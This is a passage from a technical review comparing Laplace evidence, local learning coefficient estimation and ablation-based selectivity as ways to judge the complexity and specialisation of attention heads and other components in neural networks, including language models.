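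score = (α/2)‖ŵ‖² + ½ Σ log(1 + n·aᵢ·gⱼ/α),

where ŵ now contains only that matrix's weights, aᵢ and gⱼ are the eigenvalues of its input and output-gradient factors, and the sum runs over all pairs. For one attention head, the query, key and value matrices use the whole input factor but only the part of the output-gradient factor that belongs to that head. The head's slice of the output matrix uses only its part of the input factor and the whole output-gradient factor. Adding the four scores ignores the correlations between the matrices. A subnetwork Laplace approximation over the whole head would keep them, at a much higher cost.

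The six-weight block invented earlier had eigenvalues 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0 and 0, and its rival had three eigenvalues of 1 and three of 0. Their determinant terms are 3.90 and 3.60 with α/n = 0.1, and 11.57 and 10.36 with α/n = 0.001. The first block scores higher both times, whereas the damped count reversed the order when α/n changed. This is because each term of the count levels off at one, while the logarithms in the score keep rising with curvature. The score's ranking can still change with α/n for other blocks. A block with a single eigenvalue of 100 scores above the rival at α/n = 1 and below it at α/n = 0.01.

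The papers described in this section use Laplace approximations to choose between architectures, tune weight decay or attach error bars to predictions. None of them uses such a score to identify specialised components. Like effective dimension, the score averages curvature over all inputs, so it cannot identify a specialised direction on its own.

### What the defenders have right

The Laplace evidence stays finite if the determinant includes the prior and the Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the Hessian, because every eigenvalue of A is then at least α. A completely flat direction has hᵢ = 0 and adds log 1 = 0 to the penalty, which is correct if moving along it changes nothing. A common objection is that the Hessian of a neural network is singular, so its determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite evidence, but this applies only to the version that leaves the prior out of the determinant.

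Tuning α on the training data also works fairly well in practice. Immer and colleagues gave each layer its own precision and adjusted these precisions during training. With this method, a convolutional image classifier reached 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.4% when cross-validation chose the precision. They then ranked about 40 trained networks per dataset by their Laplace evidence. The rank correlation with test accuracy was 97% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 69% on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. With K-FAC, computing the evidence every tenth pass through the data only about doubled the training time.

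The approximation also gives good error bars when used with a linearised network. Linearising replaces the network's output with a linear approximation in the weights around ŵ, so a Gaussian over weights becomes a Gaussian over outputs. Daxberger and colleagues report that sampling weights from the Gaussian and running the original network can give poor predictions. One explanation is that the Gauss-Newton matrix is the curvature of the linearised model, so predicting with the original network mixes two different models.

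### Flat, nearly flat and quartic directions

Researchers in singular learning theory object to the Laplace approximation, but their arguments concern its large-n form, in which the prior's curvature drops out and the penalty becomes (d/2) log n. The full formula can do much better. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) calls the approximation "egregiously inappropriate" for neural networks, and Murfet and colleagues likewise reject dividing by the determinant of the Hessian. According to *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020), the usual approximation is correct only when λ = d/2 and m = 1.

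The difference is clearest in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026), which studies linear regressions with six weights in which only r combinations of the weights affect the predictions, so that λ = r/2. A penalty that counts all six weights is too large by (6 − r)/2 · log n. With r = 1 and n = 10,000, the penalty is 27.6 when it should be about 4.6. This error comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), although Rao attributes it to "Laplace/BIC". MacKay showed that the full Gaussian formula is exact for linear models of this kind at any sample size. It correctly handles the redundant directions, which are perfectly flat.

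The Laplace approximation fails when a direction has no curvature but the loss rises along it. The simplest case is a one-weight model that predicts a mean of w². With the true weight at zero, K(w) = w⁴/2, and averaging exp(−nK(w)) over a prior with α = 1 gives about 0.86·n^(−1/4). The true penalty therefore grows as ¼ log n. At w = 0, only the prior contributes curvature, so the Laplace penalty is ½ log(1 + 0) = 0 for any n. Tuning α does not help, because every α gives the same Laplace evidence at w = 0.

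| Method | Growth of the penalty | Leading term at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True evidence | ¼ log n | 2.3 |
| Laplace at w = 0, unit prior | None | 0 |
| Regular count | ½ log n | 4.6 |

The same ordering holds more generally. At a minimum where the Hessian has rank r, the full Laplace penalty eventually grows as (r/2) log n, and the regular count grows as (d/2) log n. If the model can express the true distribution, λ lies between r/2 and d/2, so the full formula underestimates the penalty and the regular count overestimates it. For a network with millions of weights, the gap between the two can be very large.

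Real data complicate the example, because the fitted weight is often not exactly zero. Suppose the mean of 10,000 observations is 0.01, one standard error above the truth. The best fits are w = 0.1 and w = −0.1, where the total curvature n·4w² is 400, and Laplace at either one gives a penalty of about 3.0. MacKay recommends multiplying the evidence by the number of equivalent solutions, which here subtracts log 2 from the penalty and leaves 2.3, almost exactly right for that sample. If the mean is −0.01, the best fit is w = 0. The Gauss-Newton curvature is then zero and so is the penalty, although the exact value is about 2.8. So the score depends heavily on which side of zero the sampling error falls.

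### Evidence that depends on the prior and the coordinates

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. Even the exact evidence measures how likely the prior was to generate the training data, not how well the trained network will do on new data. A vague prior can have low evidence because it allows many bad solutions, even if the data quickly rule them out.

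They compared 25 convolutional and residual image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the prior precision α fixed at 100, networks with higher Laplace evidence tended to be more accurate. As α fell to 0.1 and then 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, although accuracy barely changed. Much of this follows from the formula, because lowering α from 100 to 0.001 adds about 5.8 to the penalty for every direction that the data determine well, which reduces the evidence more for larger networks.

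Tuning the precision made the correlation positive again, and tuning it separately for each layer worked better than using one value for the whole network. With one shared value, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks. MacKay found something similar decades earlier in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, where the evidence tracked test error much less closely when all the weights had to share one decay rate. Lotfi and colleagues object that there is no general way to decide how many precisions to tune.

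A component score is not meant to predict test accuracy, so predicting it poorly does not by itself discredit the score. The sensitivity to α is more serious, because anyone comparing two heads must decide whether to use the same precision for both, and that choice can change which head scores higher.

Tuning the prior precision doesn't remove the dependence on coordinates either. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) proves this for a network with one hidden ReLU unit, whose output is c·ReLU(ax). If the inputs are positive and the sum of their squares, divided by the noise variance, is 100, the paper's formula gives a precision of about 0.50 at a = c = 1 and about 0.01 at a = 10, c = 0.1. Both settings compute the same function, but their complexity penalties are 3.5 and 7.4.

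### Which repairs help the complexity score

Linearisation fixes the predictions and makes the evidence easier to justify, but that evidence is for the linearised model. In the w² example, the network linearised at w = 0 always outputs zero, whatever its weight. A penalty of zero is correct for that model but wrong for the original one, because the linearised calculation cannot recover the quartic term.

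*Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) addresses two problems that matter for language models. The derivation assumes that ŵ is a minimum, but engineers almost never train a network to convergence. Most modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which allow some weights to be scaled down together without changing the predictions. Scaling them down always lowers the weight-decay term, so the regularised loss has no minimum.

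They solve the first problem by keeping the gradients from the trained network but finding the minimum of the linearised loss, which is a convex problem. For the second, they give each normalised group of weights its own precision. Doubling the weights in such a group divides its curvature by four, and tuning then divides its α by four, so the ratio n·hᵢ/α is unchanged. This makes both the error bars and the penalty independent of the arbitrary scale. The method improves component scores, although it still measures only second-order curvature.

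Pal and Rai rescale each hidden ReLU unit to a standard balance between its incoming and outgoing weights before computing the evidence. Every rescaled copy of the network then gets the same evidence, precision and error bars, which repairs the predictions and one defect of the complexity estimate. But the method covers only ReLU rescaling, not the larger family of invertible matrices that can pass between an attention head's queries and keys, and it does not change the rate at which the penalty grows.

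Like Riemannian methods, *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) follows the curved shape of the low-loss region. It builds a short path of low-loss weights from the trained solution and places narrow Gaussians around points on it. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 0.096 to 0.013. Temperature scaling, a simple adjustment of the confidence levels, reached 0.028 there but did better than the new method on the larger ImageNet dataset. The method improves only the predictions, and David states that it does not estimate exact posterior masses, which a complexity score would need.

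Only Rao's correction changes the growth rate. Replacing d/2 with λ in the penalty kept the error from growing with n at every rank from one to six. Rao could do this because λ in those regressions is half the rank, but for an attention head λ has to be estimated first.

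## The case for sampling the local learning coefficient

Researchers in singular learning theory estimate the learning coefficient λ by sampling. They perturb the trained weights many times and measure how much the loss rises on average. This takes much more compute than computing a Fisher matrix. They think the extra compute is justified because degeneracy, which curvature does not capture, determines where the posterior (the distribution over weights after seeing the data) concentrates.

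For two minima, A and B, that fit the data equally well, *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives the log of the posterior odds as the difference of their LLCs times log n, plus smaller terms. If B's LLC is higher by 1/2, A's neighbourhood holds roughly √n times as much probability, which is a factor of 100 at n = 10,000 and 1,000 at n = 1,000,000. Making one direction of B four times as sharply curved only doubles A's advantage, whatever n is, so curvature is only a correction to the leading term.

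Wang and Murfet also tested whether ordinary training follows this preference. They trained transformers to classify bracket sequences, using data that two different rules classify perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. They calculated which training sequences raise one solution's LLC more than the other's, reweighted the data accordingly and retrained. The share of models that learned each rule shifted as predicted. This is encouraging, but reweighting also changes the gradients directly, so the LLC may not fully explain the shift.

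λ also does not depend on the coordinates. In the linear network whose correct product is 1, it is 1/2 at both of the equivalent settings that received different damped counts.

### From volume to average loss

Nobody can measure the volume of a low-loss region directly in millions of dimensions. The estimator uses an average loss instead:

λ̂(w*) = nβ·(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

Here w* is the trained weights, and the average E runs over weights drawn from the localised distribution

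p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

The inverse temperature nβ sets how strongly the distribution penalises high losses, and the localisation strength γ keeps the draws near w*. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) derives this distribution from the free energy of a small ball around w* by replacing the ball's hard edge with a Gaussian. Without the γ term, the sampler would have to find the best solutions anywhere in the weight space. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) describes this as far more difficult for large models.

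A short calculation shows why the average gives λ. If we ignore γ and suppose the volume law is V(ε) = c·ε^λ, the amount of weight space with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The distribution multiplies this by exp(−nβε), so the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ.

### Watanabe's theorem

The formal justification comes from Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. Let w₀ minimise the expected loss L, and let β = β₀/log n for some positive constant β₀. Averaging over the whole weight space, with no localisation, gives

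E[n·L_n(w)] = n·L_n(w₀) + λ·log n/β₀ + Uₙ·√(λ·log n/(2β₀)) + O(1),

where Uₙ is a random variable with mean zero that approaches a Gaussian as n grows. Subtracting n·L_n(w₀) and multiplying by β turns this into

λ̂ = λ + Uₙ·√(λβ₀/(2·log n)) + O(1/log n).

The random error averages to zero and the remainder vanishes, so the estimator is asymptotically unbiased, but it converges very slowly. With λ = 100, β₀ = 1 and a million examples, the standard deviation of the random error can be as high as 1.9, and a thousand times more data lowers that bound only to about 1.6.

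The theorem has four conditions:

- The weights lie in a closed, bounded region with a nonempty interior and a boundary given by analytic functions.
- The prior is a nonnegative analytic function times a positive smooth one.
- The log-ratio between the best available prediction and the prediction at w is analytic in w, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and it has finite moments up to at least the sixth.
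- Near the optimum, the mean of this log-ratio is at least some constant times the mean of its square.

The last condition holds if the model can express the true distribution or is regular. A language model is singular and almost certainly cannot express the true distribution of text, so the condition may fail. Strictly speaking, a ReLU network violates the third condition because the ReLU is not differentiable at zero. The attention-only transformers that Wang and colleagues studied avoid that problem.

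Researchers also depart from the theorem by subtracting the training loss at the trained weights. The theorem subtracts the training loss at w₀, the best weights for the whole population, which researchers don't have. Watanabe warns against using the weights that best fit the sample, because in a singular model they fit its chance features much more closely than in a regular one. The subtracted loss is then too low, which makes the estimate too high. Watanabe also gives a version that avoids subtracting this loss. It takes the average of n·L_n(w) at two values of β and divides the difference between the averages by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂. This also converges to λ, but it requires sampling twice.

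### Running the sampler

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the weights. The procedure, with step size η, is:

1. Compute the loss at the trained weights w* and start a chain there.
2. Pick a minibatch, compute the gradient g of its average loss, and update the weights: w ← w − (η/2)·(nβ·g + γ·(w − w*)) + √η·ξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise.
3. Record the loss and repeat step 2 for the chosen number of draws.
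4. Run several chains with independent noise, average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

The gradient moves the weights downhill, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise spreads them out. With exact gradients and very small steps, a long enough chain samples from the localised distribution, but using minibatches removes that guarantee. Furman and Lau tested how much this matters by comparing SGLD with a slower algorithm that uses the full gradient and corrects for the step size. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two algorithms gave almost identical estimates for every dataset size from 100 to 100,000. SGLD also came close to the known values for deep linear networks, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found that SGLD underestimated λ in every polynomial network they tested.

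Researchers check the chains by plotting the running estimate. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes common failures: the estimate explodes when the gradient term is too large, and it never levels off when the step size is too small. A chain can also escape to another part of the landscape. A negative estimate is a warning sign, because the average loss cannot fall below the loss at w* if w* is the minimum of the sampled region.

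Formal tests of convergence are harder to interpret. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies the Geweke diagnostic, which compares the start of a chain with its second half. The diagnostic suggested that most chains were far from converged, but the relative difference between the two parts was typically below 1%, so the researchers disregarded the result. That seems reasonable, but a level chain shows only that the sampler has settled, possibly on the wrong distribution.

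### One component, one kind of data

Wang and colleagues estimate the weight-refined LLC by projecting each SGLD update onto the chosen component. The gradient step, the pull towards w* and the noise change only that component's weights, and the rest stay fixed. The loss is still that of the whole network, so every step needs a forward pass through all the layers.

These scores do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the linear network with correct product 1, each weight on its own has an LLC of 1/2, and their joint LLC is also 1/2. When the correct product is 0 and both weights are zero, changing either one alone has no effect on the loss, so each has an LLC of 0, but their joint LLC is still 1/2. A component can therefore look unused because another component is switched off.

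The data-refined LLC takes both its gradients and its recorded losses from the chosen dataset. The two refinements can be combined, and the combined version is the one relevant to specialisation. Wang and colleagues predicted that a head which memorises phrases rare in code would have a lower LLC on code than on the training mix, and that an induction head would have a higher one because code is so repetitive. Both predictions held in their two-layer transformer.

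Changing the data weakens the theoretical justification for the estimate, though. The definition requires the component's trained weights to be at a local minimum of the loss on the new data, and weights trained on a broad mix of text may not be at a minimum for code alone. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the estimator's interpretation also depends on a local minimum of whichever loss is used. Wang and colleagues often score networks partway through training, when the weights are unlikely to be at a minimum even for the original data. They do not guarantee that the values are accurate, but they expect the estimates to rank two heads correctly.

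### What each setting does

| Setting | Wang and colleagues' value | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | 0.001 | Explores faster but distorts sharp directions |
| Inverse temperature nβ | 30 | Keeps draws at lower losses, nearer the minimum |
| Localisation strength γ | 200 | Pulls draws harder towards w* |
| Chains | 4 | Reduces random error and exposes disagreement |
| Draws per chain | 200 | Reduces random error and gives slow directions time to settle |
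| Burn-in | 0 | Discards early draws that still depend on the start |

With γ = 200, a weight that does not affect the loss varies with a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07. Each step removes ηγ/2, or 10%, of its displacement, so the starting point has little effect after a few dozen steps. Skipping burn-in is therefore fairly harmless. In directions that do not affect the loss, including the early draws, when the weights are still close to w*, lowers the estimate by a few percent at most.

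The step size is more worrying. Each step adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.001, or about 0.03. Wang and colleagues report Hessian eigenvalues of up to about 5,000 for the whole network during training. In a direction that sharp, the intended distribution has a width of about 0.003, so the noise in a single step is about ten times as wide. The sampler can't follow the distribution there, and the overshooting raises the estimate. Preconditioned versions of SGLD address this by adapting the step size to each weight.

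*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats the choice of inverse temperature as a trade-off. A large nβ makes the estimate more local and less biased, but the chain moves less and the estimate becomes noisier. A small nβ may let the chain cross into another basin. Watanabe's theorem with β₀ = 1 sets nβ to n/log n, which is about 72,000 for a million examples. The value of 30 would correspond to a dataset of about 150 examples.

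The ratio of γ to nβ matters too. If the loss is exactly quadratic with curvatures hᵢ, the estimator's expected value, as Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) show in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, is

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβ·hᵢ/(nβ·hᵢ + γ).

This is half the damped count from the Fisher approach with damping γ/(nβ), which is about 6.7 here, so sampling still requires a choice of damping. Sampling can improve on the Fisher approach only in directions where the loss is not quadratic, and strong localisation can hide those too. For the one-weight model that predicts a mean of w², λ is 1/4. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the penalty keeps w so close to zero that the estimator would return about 0.001. To recover 1/4, nβ would have to be well above 20,000. Directions in a real network can be much steeper than this one, but the estimator measures a quartic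 direction correctly only if the loss rises noticeably within the distance that γ allows.

The estimate depends on all these choices, so researchers usually compare components, or training checkpoints, under the same settings. This makes the comparisons fairer, but the components could still rank in a different order under a different γ.

### Reading the score as a code length

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use minimum description length, the principle that a good model gives a short encoding of the data, to explain what the LLC should mean. A sender and a receiver share a network architecture, and the sender wants to transmit n observations. In a two-part code, the sender first specifies a distribution that the network can express and then sends the data encoded with that distribution.

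There are infinitely many distributions, so the sender and receiver agree on a finite list with an entry within a tolerance ε of each one. Each entry gets a code of length log(total volume/V(ε)), where V(ε) is the volume of weights whose predictions lie within ε of that entry. A distribution that many weight settings produce therefore gets a short code. Lowering ε lengthens these codes but reduces the bits needed to send the data. The best ε is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. The total overhead, compared with a sender who knows the true distribution, then equals the complexity penalty in the free energy, λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n, plus a bounded term, which is the only part that curvature affects. For a million observations, the leading term is about 100 bits for a regular model with ten weights but only 40 for a singular one with λ = 2.

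The proof assumes that observations are independent, that the network can express the true distribution, and that every outcome has a minimum probability. Urdshals and colleagues call independence a severe assumption for language and suggest treating each context-length chunk of text as one observation.

They then give a less formal argument about compressing the weights themselves. Storing d weights on a grid with spacing h divides the weight space into cells of volume proportional to h^d. If a cell may be no larger than the acceptable region around w*, each weight needs about

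(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

bits to keep the excess loss below ε. More complex solutions should therefore need finer grids. The argument compares only volumes, however, and a cube can stick out of a long, thin region that has the same volume.

### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They estimated the LLC of each whole model with preconditioned SGLD, using nβ = 30, γ = 300 and four chains. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.

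For quantisation, they rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of levels and found the fewest levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. They also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights.

| Method | What they did | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Rounded every weight to a limited set of levels | Linear over selected checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98 |
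| Factorisation | Dropped singular values from chosen matrices | Mostly less compressible as the LLC rose, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-weight model |
| Relative noise | Added noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerated noise mostly fell as the LLC rose |
| Absolute noise | Added noise of the same size to every weight | No simple relation |
| Pruning | Removed random attention heads and retrained for 1,000 steps | No comparison, because the loss curves were too irregular |

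The quantisation result is the most impressive, but it is weaker than an R² of 0.98 suggests. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and cruder quantisation, which sets the range by the largest weight, gave worse fits. More importantly, the LLC and the required number of levels both rise during training, so any other quantity that grows steadily might fit nearly as well. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. A stronger test would compare models that have trained for the same number of steps but differ in complexity for some other reason.

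The estimates are also unrealistically low, as Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge. They are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights. For a billion weights, an LLC of 500 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight. The experiments can therefore support the predicted trend but not the formula's absolute values.

The draws also do not stay close to the trained model. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means the sampled weights raised the loss by an average of 3.3 per token, which reduces the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 28. Ji and colleagues describe the same problem in Pythia-1B, where standard localisation let the sampler move each weight by several times its own magnitude. When localisation was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the Gaussian penalty.

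Urdshals and colleagues tested the link only on whole models. Testing it on single components would mean quantising one head at a time and comparing the precision each head needs with its weight-refined LLC.

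## The case for establishing specialisation by intervention

Specialisation concerns which inputs a model needs a component for, so advocates of intervention argue that researchers have to change the component and see which predictions get worse. Even if quantising a language model's attention heads one at a time showed that each head's weight-refined LLC perfectly predicted how much precision its weights need, this would not show that any head is specialised.

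A score averaged over all inputs loses this information, however accurate it is. The data-refined LLC avoids this by using one class of input at a time, but it measures only the effect of small changes to the weights. If an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one position, small changes to its query and key matrices hardly affect its output. Those matrices would then look simple on every class, even if some predictions would fail without the attention pattern they produce.

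Observing an attention head without changing it can also mislead. TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions from tables, and *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares two heads in its first layer whose attention is equally concentrated. Ablating one had about five times the effect of ablating any other head in any layer, while ablating the other had little effect.

### Replacing an output or cutting a connection

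In an ablation, the later layers compute as usual from whatever replaces the head's output. The damage is the resulting increase in loss.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a reference set, which removes only the part that varies between inputs. Resampling ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text, chosen at random, which keeps the values realistic but can insert false information.

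Suppose a head outputs a single number, 4 after true statements and 2 after false ones. Zero ablation changes the output to 0, mean ablation changes it to 3 if the reference set is balanced, and resampling sets it to 4 or 2 at random. If another head always outputs 4, zero ablation may do a lot of damage if later layers rely on that constant, but mean ablation and resampling will do none.

A head's output has to be replaced before the output matrix mixes the heads together. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the mixing, which removes part of every head's contribution. On GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads, the effects measured with this method and the correct one were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

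Ablating a whole head also cannot show which later component uses its output. Path patching, which *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) recommends for this purpose, changes a single connection. To test whether head A affects the answer through a later head B:

1. Run the original prompt and an altered prompt with a different correct answer, and save every component's output.
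2. Run the original prompt again, but replace A's contribution to B's input with the one from the altered prompt. Hold the other components at their saved values, and record B's new output.
3. Run the original prompt once more with B's new output inserted, let the later layers recompute, and measure how much the answer changes.

### A selectivity score

Divide text into classes, where class c makes up a share p_c of the tokens, and let Δ_c be the average increase in loss on class c when we ablate a component. A simple selectivity score is the share of the total damage that falls on that class:

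selectivity for c = p_c·Δ_c / Σ p_k·Δ_k.

Here are two invented heads, with damage in nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural):

| Class | Share of tokens | Head A: damage per token | Head A: share of damage | Head B: damage per token | Head B: share of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10% | 0.1800 | 90% | 0.02 | 10% |
| News | 50% | 0.0020 | 5% | 0.02 | 50% |
| Fiction | 40% | 0.0025 | 5% | 0.02 | 40% |
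| All text | 100% | 0.0200 | 100% | 0.02 | 100% |

Ablating either head does 0.02 nats of damage on average, but A is specialised for code and B is general-purpose. Code's share of the damage is nine times its share of the tokens for A and equal to it for B. A class's share of the damage should always be read against its share of the tokens, since half of B's damage falls on news only because half the text is news. This score works badly when ablation improves some predictions, because negative damage in one class can push another's share above 100%. In that case it is safer to report the damage to each class.

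*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) contains a similar case in a trained transformer. Zeroing one set of four first-layer heads raised the average loss from 1.706 to 1.823, and zeroing another set raised it to 1.802. But accuracy on a probe task fell from 84% to 15% when the first set was zeroed and stayed at about 85% when the second was.

The choice of damage measure can also make heads look selective when they are not. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of Huang's word-copying problems right and none of the arithmetic problems. If we measured damage by accuracy, ablation could not make arithmetic any worse, so every head that harmed copying would appear perfectly selective. Huang used log-probabilities instead. Ablating the five heads that mattered most for copying raised the loss on new copying examples by an average of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads. It also raised the loss on arithmetic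 by about 0.27 nats. The gap between the two tasks was larger than for most random sets of heads, but 8% of random sets would be expected to show a gap at least as large, and this rose to 27% in a larger rerun. So these heads matter for copying, but Huang could not show that they are specialised for it.

### Tests on larger language models

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads with particular roles in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. They split reasoning problems into steps, labelled each step with one of eight functions, and trained a classifier to predict the function from the heads' outputs. They treated the heads that contributed most to the classifier as candidates. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the number of candidates per function ranged from 59 for mathematical calculation to 139 for inference.

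They then scaled the candidates' outputs almost to zero and compared the result with silencing an equal number of random heads. Their "accuracy" is the share of answers that stayed roughly the same as before. For two functions, retrieving information from the context and recalling stored knowledge, they also tested each set of heads on the other function. This makes it possible to calculate selectivity, here after subtracting the damage from random heads and weighting both functions equally:

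| Model | Heads silenced | Retrieval answers unchanged | Recall answers unchanged | Selectivity for own function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 84.7% | 83.8% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8.2% | 33.3% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 75.3% | 38.4% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3% | 53.5% | |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.2% | 57.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.2% | 30.3% | 85% |

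(The 100% counts retrieval heads as doing no damage to recall, since they did slightly less than random heads.)

Silencing the retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B had by far the largest effect, but also the least selective. It changed more recall answers than silencing the recall heads did, perhaps because a model has to read the question before it can recall anything. The selection method also failed in places. In Llama-3.2-3B, silencing the supposed mathematics heads left 80% of the mathematics answers unchanged, compared with 70% for random heads.

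Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sorted heads by what they attend to while a model solves true-or-false logic problems. For example, "fact-retrieval" heads attend to the stated truth values, and "splitting" heads attend to commas. In Qwen3-14B, mean-ablating the top 64 fact-retrieval heads reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74. Ablating 64 splitting heads reduced it by 0.39, and ablating random heads from outside these groups increased it by 0.04.

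The separation was less clear in the other model families. Ablating eight heads was enough to reduce Llama-3.1-8B to about the same accuracy whichever group the heads came from, and Mistral-7B did badly even when the ablated heads were random. The ablations are good evidence that these heads matter for logic in Qwen3. A claim of specialisation also needs evidence that the heads matter little for other tasks, which the ablations don't provide because they used only logic problems.

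Comparison with randomly chosen heads can overturn an otherwise convincing result. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe to estimate a mathematics problem's difficulty from a model's internal vectors. They identified four last-layer heads in Qwen2.5-7B that responded to easy problems and four that responded to hard ones. Amplifying the "easy" heads and suppressing the "hard" ones lowered the estimated difficulty at every level. But when they repeated the test with a separately trained probe, intervening on the chosen heads changed the estimate by −0.135, while intervening on random heads changed it by −0.370. In a DeepSeek model, the chosen heads had a much larger effect than random ones (−0.653 against −0.073). The evidence for specialised heads is therefore much stronger for the DeepSeek model than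 for Qwen.

A few random heads are not enough for a control. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) describes a head in a seven-billion-weight model whose removal cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 68.8% to 1.4%. Of three random early-layer heads, two had almost no effect when removed, but removing the third lowered accuracy by 45 points. The paper draws no conclusion from this and recommends testing 10 to 20 random heads from each range of layers. The set of heads available for the draw also matters. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* excludes the 20 highest-ranked components from its random draws, which makes the control less harmful than a truly random choice. Huang draws from all 144 heads.

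### Objections to ablation

Critics point out that the measured damage depends on the replacement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the replacements on a common scale. They pair each statement with a near-identical one that has the opposite truth value, and they measure how much of the original difference remains after an intervention. A dose of 1 leaves the signal alone, 0 removes the difference and −1 swaps in the value for the opposite statement. For the head that outputs 4 after true statements and 2 after false ones, the doses are:

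| Replacement | New output | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling | 4 or 2 | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |

Zero ablation is meant to remove the head's information, but here it makes every statement look extremely false. It would badly damage predictions about true statements and might improve those about false ones, so the head could seem to specialise in true statements even though it treats both kinds alike. Mean ablation avoids this problem here, but the mean depends on the reference set. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), for example, averages over 29 training tasks for one of its tests, and other tasks would give a different mean. The best response is to repeat the ablation with several replacements and trust only the selectivity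 that persists across them.

Another objection to ablation is that other heads can compensate for the one removed, making it look unimportant. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that the net response of backup heads grew as retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent compensation exists before the ablation. They studied how four models judge whether statements are true, and found 52 neurons and other directions that steadily counteract the main signal. When an ablation weakens that signal, the counteracting effect weakens too, which looks like compensation.

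Researchers can partly deal with compensation by ablating groups. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing the four important heads separately lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 points, or 37 in total, but removing them together lowered it by 69. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) removed 94.7% of GPT-2 small's in-context copying by ablating a whole group of heads with closely connected weights. Such results can show that a group is specialised without showing that any single member is.

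Ablation also averages over inputs, so it can miss rare uses. If removing a head raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in 100,000, this adds only 0.00005 nats to the average damage. A selectivity score computed over broad classes would hide the effect. We can look for such uses by sorting individual tokens by damage, but we then have to test any pattern we find on new text, because the largest values in any long list are partly due to chance. That test still covers only the kinds of text in the sample.

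Finally, ablation changes activations, whereas complexity measures concern weights. Replacing a component's output can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the damage may come from that abnormal state as well as from the lost information. Defenders of ablation can reply that specialisation is defined by a component's effect on the loss, which removing the component tests more directly than slightly changing its weights. I find this reply persuasive when the question is what depends on a component, but ablation still does not measure complexity.

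### Susceptibilities

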